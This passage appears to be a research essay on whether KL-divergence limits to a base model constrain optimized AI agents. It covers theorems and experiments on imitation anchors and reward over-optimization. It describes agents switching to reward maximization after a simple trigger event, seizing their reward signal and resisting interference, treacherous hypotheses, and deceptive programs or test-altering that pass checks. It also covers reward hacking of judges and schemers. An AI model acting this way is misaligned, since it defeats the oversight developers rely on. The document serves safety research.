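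The initial weights favour short programs. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. When the list includes every possible program, this method is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s and that no computer can run exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes it. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a one-line program can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million.

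In the paper's setting, trusted people choose the first k actions in one long history of actions and observations. An optimizer then chooses the actions and tries to maximize its total reward U, with a cap on its KL divergence from ξ over the rest of its lifetime. The designers want the cap to keep it from earning near-maximal reward, because they suspect only a dangerous policy could earn that much. For example, an agent that could take control of its own reward signal might set it permanently to the maximum, and would then have to stop people from interfering.

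### The price of switching

Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, such as an action that will probably send an email to the White House. Let v be any total reward below the best achievable. The theorem states that some policy π earns more than v on average, according to the predictor's own model of the environment, while

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats,

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ(history)) + d.

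Here ξ(history) is the probability the predictor assigns to everything so far, and d is a constant. Cohen and colleagues state the bound as Δ/ln 2, which is looser than the one their proof gives.

For every program ν on the list, the proof constructs a second program, ν′, that does what ν does until E happens, then searches for a policy that earns more than v and follows it. ν′ adds to ν a test for E, a definition of U, a stopping target for the search, and some fixed code for searching and switching. These additions take at most Δ bits in total, so ν′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of human data changes the ratio of their weights. Because every ν has such a counterpart, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight is on programs that predict reward maximization once E happens.

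The imitator averages over all its hypotheses, so it gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximizer gives it. The KL divergence is an average of log ratios that are each at most Δ · ln 2, so it is also at most Δ · ln 2.

K(U) adds little to Δ, because a very short program can add up rewards. The target could add more, because the probability of a long history is a tiny number with many digits. But v can be any value below the optimum, so one can round v · ξ(history) down to a simple number and lose little reward. Keeping ten binary digits, for instance, takes about ten bits plus the bits needed to state the number's size, and gives up at most about 0.2 percent of the best reward.

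Cohen and colleagues call d small but give no figure for the total. Suppose Δ is 500 bits. The imitator may then give reward maximization a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, yet a policy can switch to it with certainty while staying within 347 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. If the agent then writes a million tokens, this averages 0.00035 nats per token. A lifetime cap of 4.6 nats is far too tight for a policy to switch with certainty, but it still allows a switch with a probability of about 1.3 percent.

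A quantilizer does much better here. With q = 0.01, it can multiply the imitator's tiny probability of reward maximization by at most 100, so that probability stays negligible. The inequality in the proof doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer can reach near-maximal reward unless q is as small as 2^(−500).

Under a KL cap, the agent can also choose when to deviate from the imitator. KL divergence adds up over time, and a policy that copies the imitator adds none. The agent can therefore copy the imitator until a simple unprecedented event occurs, then use all the divergence the cap allows to switch to different behavior.

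Capping total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A cap of 0.1 would let the optimizer move ten percentage points of probability onto an action that the trusted policy never takes, whereas any finite KL cap with a perfect anchor forbids that action.

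### How little more data helps

The number of human actions, k, does not appear in the bound. More data matters mainly because more simple events will already have happened, and those can't serve as the trigger. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to someone in the past month with the simplest new thing that happened in their second month of life. The recent one takes only slightly longer to describe.

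The paper's second proposition is that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of time and the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses the arrival of time step T as the event, which has complexity of about K(T). Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have short descriptions, so there is always a simple time step ahead.

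That time step may lie far beyond the end of any real agent's life, but ordinary time steps also have short descriptions. Writing down T takes roughly log2 T bits, plus some to mark where the number ends, which comes to about 40 bits at step one billion and 51 bits at step one trillion. A thousandfold increase in experience adds about 11 bits to this estimate, or between 7 and 8 nats. The number of bits needed to state the search target also grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the history's length.

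Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain. They conclude that developers who want an anchor for a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. In a chat, an agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the anchor for the agent. After each student reply, a small network scored the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

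They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token but could not tune it. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from making any progress. So they built a limit on the total KL for the whole episode into the policy network. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

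The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns leave room for more turns before the episode ends. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used some of it on a few unlikely silences at the start. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost no budget. The agent also used some budget once to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too little to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but the agent used almost all of it moving toward silence, with moderate success.

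OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo chat model then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimized teacher won, with 95 percent margins of error of two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
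| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

If a policy always produces one kind of conversation and stays within 10 nats of the anchor, the anchor must produce that kind with a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one training conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent is farther from the people behind the data than from the model that imitates them. But they are guessing, since they did not count such conversations. Web text presumably includes broken transcripts with blank turns, and Mixtral's tendency to continue a silence may partly be an accurate prediction of those.

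Retraining the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the longer chats should have looked more normal if per-token divergence were what mattered. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence, because an agent can use some of its KL budget once to change its behaviour, then keep the new behaviour for the rest of the episode.

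After the agent incurs the KL penalty for switching behaviour, it avoids incurring it again only while the base model has the earlier behaviour in its context. In a new conversation, Mixtral would again predict a talkative teacher, and the agent would incur the penalty again. An assistant that answers short, separate questions therefore benefits less from a single switch than the theorem's agent, which works through one long history.

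Safety training shows a similar pattern. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that most of the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base models is in the first few tokens of a reply. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), this is because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once the reply has opened as one, so training has little left to change in the later tokens. In this case the designers want the low-KL switch, from complying to refusing, although the 2024 paper traces several vulnerabilities to it.

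The Mixtral experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern that its demonstrators would rarely show, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm another step of the argument, that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence was simple and probably also optimal for this reward, but it was not simple because it was optimal. No agent waited for an unprecedented event. The experiment also used only one base model, so it doesn't show how the KL divergence needed to switch to the simple pattern changes as the imitator improves.

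### Two ways for an imitator to get stronger

The theorem would hold even if every demonstrator were harmless and unskilled, because the skill comes from the search inside ν′, and the base model only has to give that program a tiny probability. The argument about competent harm relies instead on the base model's own skill.

The theorem weakens one reason to expect a better-trained anchor to be safer, but it gives no reason to expect the anchor to become more dangerous as it learns more. The bound on the penalty for switching rises with more data, though extremely slowly.

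But a pretrained network can also get stronger by coming closer to the ideal reasoner. A weak network probably can't represent a pattern like "behave normally until E, then search for the plan with the most reward", so it gives that pattern no special probability. A stronger network might represent it, and then the constraint would restrict switching less as capability grows. Cohen and colleagues hint at this when they advise wariness about increasingly careful and open-minded learning systems, but their proof covers only the ideal reasoner, not networks that approach it. They cite Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but they don't assume that the theory carries over.

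*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) considers imitators that nobody optimizes against. It examines six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and rejects all of them. In the 500-bit example, someone who only samples from the imitator will practically never see the reward maximizer, but an optimizer with a KL budget can amplify that tiny probability enough for it to matter.

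*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models omits the KL penalty. The 2024 description of language models as KL-regularized therefore no longer fits all of them.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that acts only on what its leading hypotheses agree about. It ranks the hypotheses by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

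Cohen and colleagues propose this pessimistic imitator as the anchor. If the true description of the demonstrator starts with weight w, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Call the pessimistic imitator A and the trusted demonstrator T. Then A(x) ≤ T(x) for every x, so every log ratio against A is at least as large as the one against T, and

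KL(P‖T) ≤ KL(P‖A).

Any policy within the budget of A is therefore within the same budget of T, a guarantee the ordinary Bayesian imitator could not provide. The rival programs from the proof lose their influence because the true hypothesis can override them. If the demonstrator would never do something, A gives it probability zero, so no finite budget allows it.

With this anchor, an imitator that learns better asks for help less often, but the constraint does not get tighter. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with an employee who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the choices clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator considers about half a million hypotheses. At one point, its leading hypotheses gave a particular choice probabilities between 11 and 44 percent, so it used the lowest, 11 percent. It asked for help an average of 487 times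 per run across 20 runs, each with 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit.

The general guarantee is much weaker. Let θ be the chance of asking at each step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³.

The imitator must ask less and less often, but it may never stop asking. If its chance of asking falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum of cubes is finite, but it still asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The bound on that sum can also be enormous, about 5 × 10¹⁹ with two possible actions, w at one in a thousand, and α low enough to keep the risk of losing the true hypothesis at 1 percent. Because α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this a weakness and do not know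 whether a better bound is possible.

The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings, and someone has to choose α without knowing w. No one knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues consider an ensemble of models a possible step, but where catastrophes are possible, they hesitate to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proposes a related method that is efficient, draws on several models and can abstain instead of producing an output. Its guarantee does not require knowing which models are safe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) take a different approach in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent considers a very large loss possible, so it becomes averse to novel schemes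 after a long run of high rewards.

Cohen announced the pessimistic imitator in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where commenters discussed how many questions it would have to ask. One commenter imagined N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with all the rest, which are right. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision is the exceptional one, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows as 1/w, where w is the prior weight on the correct hypothesis. For a realistic description of a human, the commenter put w below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

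Cohen agreed with the example but thought it unrepresentative. Most wrong hypotheses would mispredict almost anything, such as the next paragraph of text, so the early data would eliminate many at once. The hard cases are treacherous hypotheses, which predict the demonstrator correctly until an error would do the most damage. The number of questions then depends on their weight relative to the truth. Cohen expected the honest hypothesis to be simpler, because a treacherous program must compute both the truth and when to depart from it. The commenter replied that a program is not always longer than the parts it computes, and that if treacherous programs were 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there could be around 2¹⁰⁰ of them ahead of it.

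Another participant sketched an algorithm for demonstrators who act deterministically. If the treacherous hypotheses have total weight ε and the truth has weight at least δ, the algorithm needs on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. The first commenter accepted this for the deterministic case but still thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A third participant thought most of the danger comes from differences between neural network training and Bayesian learning, and this analysis does not cover those differences.

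The remedy also limits what the optimizer can achieve. People can recognize a good malaria cure without being able to find one, and finding one may require steps that no demonstrator would take. An anchor that rules out everything the demonstrator would never do may rule out those steps too. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for an agent that is somewhat better than humans and avoids catastrophe, rather than for the best possible performance.

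## The case that a stronger base model makes the same budget safer

A stronger base model could make the same budget safer. It may imitate careful people more closely and so make fewer accidental errors. It may attempt harm less often, even if more of its attempts succeed. It may also do good work with less selection, which would reduce the need to optimize toward extreme scores. The theorem about ideal imitators weakens only the argument from closer imitation, and mainly under a KL cap.

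### Closer imitation and fewer accidents

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from demonstrations, have proved that close imitation also keeps costs close. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) gives a bound for a task of T steps. If ε is the total variation distance between the imitator's behaviour and the demonstrator's, their total expected costs differ by at most

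2 · ε · T · (largest cost of a single step).

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the difference is at most a fifth of the worst single-step cost. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) contains a similar result for controlled physical systems, if small changes in a trajectory change its cost only slightly.

These bounds cover an imitator that acts alone. To extend the idea to a quantilizer, treat a whole text as one action and let t be the probability that the trusted policy does serious harm. A base within total variation distance ε of the trusted policy does harm with probability at most t + ε, so

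quantilizer's probability of harm ≤ (t + ε) / q.

Suppose t is one in a million and q is 0.01. With ε = 0.001, the ceiling is 10 percent; with ε = 0.0001, it is 1 percent; and with perfect imitation, it is 0.01 percent. A developer who could show that ε had fallen tenfold would have a ceiling nearly ten times lower without changing q. The ceiling holds for any kind of harm and any scorer.

Making ε small enough is hard. Even if all the training text came from trusted people who never do the harm in question, the base model's probability of that harm could be about as large as KL(T‖B), its excess loss in nats. To cap the quantilizer's probability of harm at 1 percent with q = 0.01, the excess loss over a whole text would have to stay below about 0.0001 nats. A model with an excess loss of only 0.001 nats per token reaches 1 nat after a thousand tokens. Its real probability of harm may be far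 lower than the bound allows, since most prediction errors are harmless, but we can't infer that from the bound.

The imitator also has to act in the conditions it trained in. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* proves that adding a safety filter only after training can make the error grow with the square of the number of steps, because the imitator never learned to recover from the situations the filter leads to. An optimizer that steers an imitator into unfamiliar situations might cause similar errors. Cohen and colleagues warn that an optimizer can exploit obscure possibilities that a Bayesian imitator cannot confidently rule out.

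The case for closer imitation is more convincing for accidents. Return to the version of the worked example in which sound programs and successful deceptions both get full marks on the tests. Now suppose that a tenth of the weak model's honest passing programs contain an oversight that destroys users' files, but only a hundredth of the strong model's do. Among the programs with full marks, the shares are

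weak base: 10% accidents + 0.5% deceptions = 10.5%

strong base: 1% accidents + 1.2% deceptions = 2.2%.

With the strong base, deceptions become more common, but the total share of harmful programs falls by almost four fifths. Whether the swap is an improvement depends on how much worse a deliberate deception is than an accident. If each deception does ten times as much damage as an accident, the strong base is still slightly better (13 against 15 in the same units), but at twenty times it is worse.

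### Fewer attempts at harm

The original worked example gave both models an inclination of 1 percent. Suppose instead that the strong model attempts deception in only 0.01 percent of its draws, while 60 percent of its attempts still succeed. Its harmful mass is then

0.0001 × 0.60 = 0.00006,

which is lower than the weak model's 0.0001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies this by at most 100, so about 0.6 percent of its selections are harmful, compared with 1 percent for the weak base.

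| Share of outputs that are successful deceptions | Weak base | Strong base, inclination 1% | Strong base, inclination 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw from the base | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 45% | 0.6% |
| KL penalty that multiplies the odds by 100 | 1% | 38% | 0.6% |
| KL cap of 4.6 nats, worst case | 57% | 94% | 54% |

The hundredfold drop in inclination outweighs the sixtyfold rise in competence. Under a KL cap, the lower inclination reduces the strong base's worst case from 94 to 54 percent, only slightly below the weak base's 57 percent. A developer who relies on a KL cap therefore still faces a high risk if the reward strongly favours deception.

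Whether inclination would fall depends on why the weak model attempted deception. A weak model may fail to infer from the prompt that the author is a careful engineer, and so mix in the habits of other authors. A better predictor would make that mistake less often. But if 1 percent of the people who write in that context are deceptive, better prediction would not push the rate below 1 percent. A fall in inclination is therefore most plausible when the prompt and the training data make it clear that the author is trustworthy.

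A model could also have harmful aims of its own, apart from those of the writers it imitates. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses training a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger and possibly misaligned one, in the hope of copying its skills without its aims. One version starts again from the original pretrained model. This works best if that model is not itself coherently misaligned, which would mean consistently pursuing aims its developers would reject. Redwood Research considers this a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than the strong ones of the time, such as GPT-4.5.

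The assumption is less certain for stronger models. Redwood Research acknowledges that training a smart AI that appears to perform well might consistently produce a schemer, a model that secretly works against its developers, and says its method may be hopeless in that case. Misalignment might also arise during something closer to pretraining if models start reasoning in internal states that people can't read. Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't guarantee the low inclination in the table, because a base model without any aims of its own can still imitate a deceptive author in 1 percent of its draws.

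Redwood Research also hopes, more speculatively, that even a model that has learned to predict schemers may be safer than one coherent schemer. If it samples from many possible schemers with different strategies, some will have poor strategies that people can detect. A quantilizer could remove part of this advantage by discarding detectable schemes if they score badly.

### Less selection for the same performance

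The comparisons so far kept q at 0.01 for both models. But a developer who needs only the performance that the weak base gave at that setting can select much less strictly from the strong one. If half of the strong model's draws are sound programs, q = 50 percent is enough. With its original harmful mass of 0.006, the quantilizer's risk is then at most

0.006 / 0.5 = 1.2%,

instead of 60 percent at q = 0.01. The other 98.8 percent of the selected programs are sound. The weak base at q = 0.01 gave 99 percent sound programs and 1 percent deceptions, so the two systems are now about equally useful and about equally risky.

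Let s be the share of a model's draws that are sound programs and h the share that are harmful. The least selection that gives mostly sound programs is q close to s, which caps harm at about h/s. At equal performance, the stronger model is therefore safer if s rises by a larger factor than h. In the example, s rises 25-fold, from 2 to 50 percent, while h rises 60-fold, so the weak model is still somewhat safer when each model uses the least selection it needs.

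The result reverses if the weak model writes sound programs in only 0.5 percent of its draws. It would then need q = 0.005, and its risk would be 2 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the strong model at q = 0.5. Switching to the strong model is therefore safer if the developer raises q to keep performance fixed. If the developer instead keeps the budget fixed at q = 0.005, successful deceptions would fill the entire top fraction, so every selected program would be deceptive.

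The same reversal can happen with KL divergence. Mroueh's ceiling on the gain in reward, σ · √(2 · KL), implies that

KL needed ≥ gain² / (2σ²),

so halving the gain that a developer needs cuts the minimum KL to a quarter. Suppose the weak model has to improve by 3σ to reach some standard and the strong one by only 1σ. The minimum budgets are 4.5 and 0.5 nats. By the grouping formula from the worked example, the worst-case share of deceptions is about 56 percent for the weak base at 4.5 nats and 19 percent for the strong base at 0.5. With the same 4.6-nat cap for both, it was 57 and 94 percent. These budgets are minimums, though, and real training may need a good deal more.

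Selecting less strictly helps less when deceptive programs only tie with sound ones instead of outscoring them. Among the strong model's programs with full marks, 1.2 percent are deceptive, however strictly the developer selects among them. Relaxing q further would lower the share of deceptive programs among those selected only by letting in programs that fail the tests.

Some advice to developers reflects the less-selection argument. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists larger models among the remedies for over-optimization, in which further increases in proxy reward bring less of what the designers want. Its reason is that larger models have more room to increase reward at a smaller KL distance. But the same ability lets them reach more proxy reward if the developer keeps the same KL budget.

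In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured how much models of different sizes improve from reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on mathematics, coding and science problems fell from 4.4 percent for a policy of 9 billion parameters to 1.9 percent for one of 200 billion. This fits the idea that a strong model has less to gain from optimization, though Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models are part of the cause. They also see the shrinking gain as a problem and call for methods that get more out of reinforcement learning. Developers who share that aim will use a better base model to reach higher performance, not to reach the same performance with a smaller budget.

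### What experiments on model size have found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimization in language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts and optimized language models against these proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. Under best-of-N it followed

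gold gain = d · (a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b).

Gao and colleagues then compared two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although they had thought the larger policy might over-optimize substantially faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far the policy exploits the proxy's errors, was also almost the same. The larger policy started out better and gained less. Repeating the comparison with a proxy 250 times as large gave similar results. Following Korbak and colleagues' reading of the base as a prior, Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may differ only in modeling the human demonstrations more accurately.

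At a fixed budget, this result favours neither side. The larger model had a smaller real gain and the same gap, so a larger share of its apparent improvement was false, but the amount of exploitation did not grow. At fixed performance, the result favours the larger model, which started from a higher gold score and could match the smaller one with less optimization. But the evidence is thin. In a forum summary, lead author leogao called it "very preliminary evidence" that a larger policy adds little optimization pressure. Even so, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites a finding that policy size does not change the shape of the curve as part of its justification for its choice of policy.

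Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, got a result more favourable to large models with a different kind of training. Their methods train a policy directly on pairs of texts, raising the odds of the preferred one relative to the base, without a separate reward model. They trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three training objectives and seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries from the dataset.

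The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none under one objective. But the small model also moved much farther from its base under the same penalty settings. The experiment therefore fixed the penalty but let the divergence vary, and part of the larger models' advantage came from staying closer to the base.

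Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well a summary's length alone predicted the log ratio between its probabilities under the trained model and the base model. Length predicted this ratio much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, which suggests that the small model made the cruder error of treating length as quality. This supports the claim that stronger models make fewer simple mistakes. However, models of every size relied more on length when the KL budget was small, so a tight budget did not prevent the shortcut.

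In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, revised the scaling law by adding the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had varied this amount but found no clean formula for its effect. For a proxy that learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses, Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

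where K is the KL budget in nats and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The term with K is Mroueh's ceiling again. The other arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about the rest, and the best of n normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ · √(2 ln n) above the mean.

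With p = 0.01, the data term is about 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. A KL budget beyond that does not raise the limit on real improvement, but it gives the optimizer more room to exploit the proxy. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold gain grew almost exactly as the square root of ln M, which explained 99.2 percent of the variation for their smallest proxy. Plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root form.

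The new law does not settle whether a stronger base is safer. The experiment took all its responses from one fixed model of 4 billion parameters, and the theorem assumes a base whose choices are independent of the rewards, so it leaves out that a strong base is already more likely to produce good responses. But the law does suggest a danger in keeping the old KL budget. If a stronger model writes kinds of responses that the old comparisons do not cover, fewer of those comparisons are useful, which is like lowering p. A tenfold drop in p lowers the data term by up to 2.3 nats, so the old budget could then exceed what the preference data can support.

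Two other studies from 2026 varied the size of the policy while keeping the scorer fixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, all with the same KL coefficient. GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak judge, set the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger judges later checked the same answers. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how many of the criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini were rejected by all three stronger judges.

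The larger models earned more reward from the stronger judges. But the share of false credits started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. When a better judge set the reward for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. In this experiment, exploitation depended heavily on the quality of the judge and almost not at all on the size of the model.

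Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a mixed result for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge and used a 32-billion-parameter judge for the gold ratings. When the small judge gave its verdict directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When the small judge reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, but its gold rating began to fall after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps.

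Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though their curves do not show why. The curves are plotted against training steps, not KL divergence, so the largest policy may only have moved away from its base faster. The gold ratings also miss some flaws. In one run with direct verdicts, 94 percent of the stories had the same opening line when the gold rating peaked.

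None of these experiments measured how often a base model attempts serious harm or how often such attempts succeed. Except on the benchmark problems that Hou and colleagues used, they measured success by another model's judgment of quality, and the typical failure was a worse summary or an answer that got credit for something it left out. Gao notes in a forum summary that the 2022 setup ignores any mismatch between the gold labels and what people really want, which may be most of the difficulty. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws may no longer hold once models can do so.

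## The case that the anchor decides little either way

The arguments for and against a stronger base model both assume that distance from the base distribution is a useful guide to danger. But KL divergence measures how improbable a policy's texts are under the base model, which may be only loosely related to the harm they do. If so, the base model's strength matters little, and developers should worry about the proxy reward instead.

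### Form and plan

Game-playing programs of the 2010s often found high-scoring solutions that no designer wanted. The forum question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* asks why language models seem to do this less, and whether the explanation is scale, imitation of humans or the training objective. Newer objectives limit how much each training update can change the probabilities of actions, so the questioner expected a model to avoid a bizarre strategy unless it had already succeeded with something similar. But the questioner conceded that designers want to limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions.

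One respondent doubted that the KL term does much for safety. Their intuition was that it works sentence by sentence. It keeps out gibberish and, if strong enough, forces the model to write natural English, but it hardly constrains long-term plans. The model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to an egregious reward hack.

The arithmetic of KL divergence supports this intuition. Suppose a coding model can either fix a bug or alter the tests, and the base model alters the tests one time in a hundred. A policy that always alters them and then continues as the base model would is 4.6 nats from the base model, however long its answer is. A harmless policy that fixes the bug but writes in an odd style, at 0.05 nats per token, is 100 nats away after 2,000 tokens, so it uses more than twenty times as much of the KL budget.

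*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar point about a method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The KL penalty applies at each token where the policy departs from the reference model, but the reward depends only on the final answers. The paper argues that training therefore tends to change the few tokens of the answer and leave the reasoning alone. This argument is based on the number of tokens changed, but changing a single token can add a large penalty. If the reference model has only a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong answer after sound reasoning, contradicting that reasoning adds about 14 nats, and a small change earlier in the text may add less.

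A few tokens can certainly redirect a whole answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The first version's predictions were almost the same as the base's at more than 83 percent of token positions, and the second's at more than 98 percent. The first version was trained without a KL penalty, so something else must have kept it close to the base at most positions.

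The team then had the base model answer competition mathematics problems, substituting the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. For the version with smaller changes, about 38 substitutions per answer, fewer than 4 percent of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8 percent to the trained model's 25 percent. Substituting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers erased the gain.

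These substitutions are few, but together they may add up to a large divergence from the base. If the base gave each of the 38 tokens a probability of 20 percent, choosing all of them with certainty would take about 61 nats. That is only 0.06 nats per token averaged over the answer, but a cap of 4.6 nats on the whole answer would allow just two such choices. The form-and-plan objection is therefore stronger against a loose penalty per token than against a tight cap on the total. The experiment also measured mathematical skill, not harm, and the team concluded that training mostly steers the model toward reasoning the base could already reach. If so, the contents of the base still matter.

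In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to reward hack and disclosed it less in their reasoning.

In an earlier online exchange about KL budgets, one participant suggested that every policy known to be safe may have an unsafe one within a reasonable KL divergence, because a small part of a policy's behaviour can be enough to make it dangerous. A budget would then keep a policy that changes at random from becoming unsafe, but not one that optimizes. This is a good reason to distrust KL budgets, but it doesn't make the base model's strength irrelevant, because the KL divergence to the unsafe policy still depends on how often the base model does the unsafe thing.

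### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt that a small KL budget limits over-optimization. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the proxy's error. If X has a heavy tail under the base model and V does not, some policies reach arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base. As that divergence shrinks, their average true value falls back to the base's level or lower. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

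The proof constructs the policy. Shift the rewards so that their average under the base is zero, and let h(t) be the base's chance of a reward above a high threshold t. The new policy raises this chance to c/t, where c is a constant, and otherwise keeps the base's proportions. Rewards above t then contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/h(t)).

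With a heavy tail, for every positive a, h(t) exceeds exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than a·t, so the divergence is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain in reward stays at about c or more.

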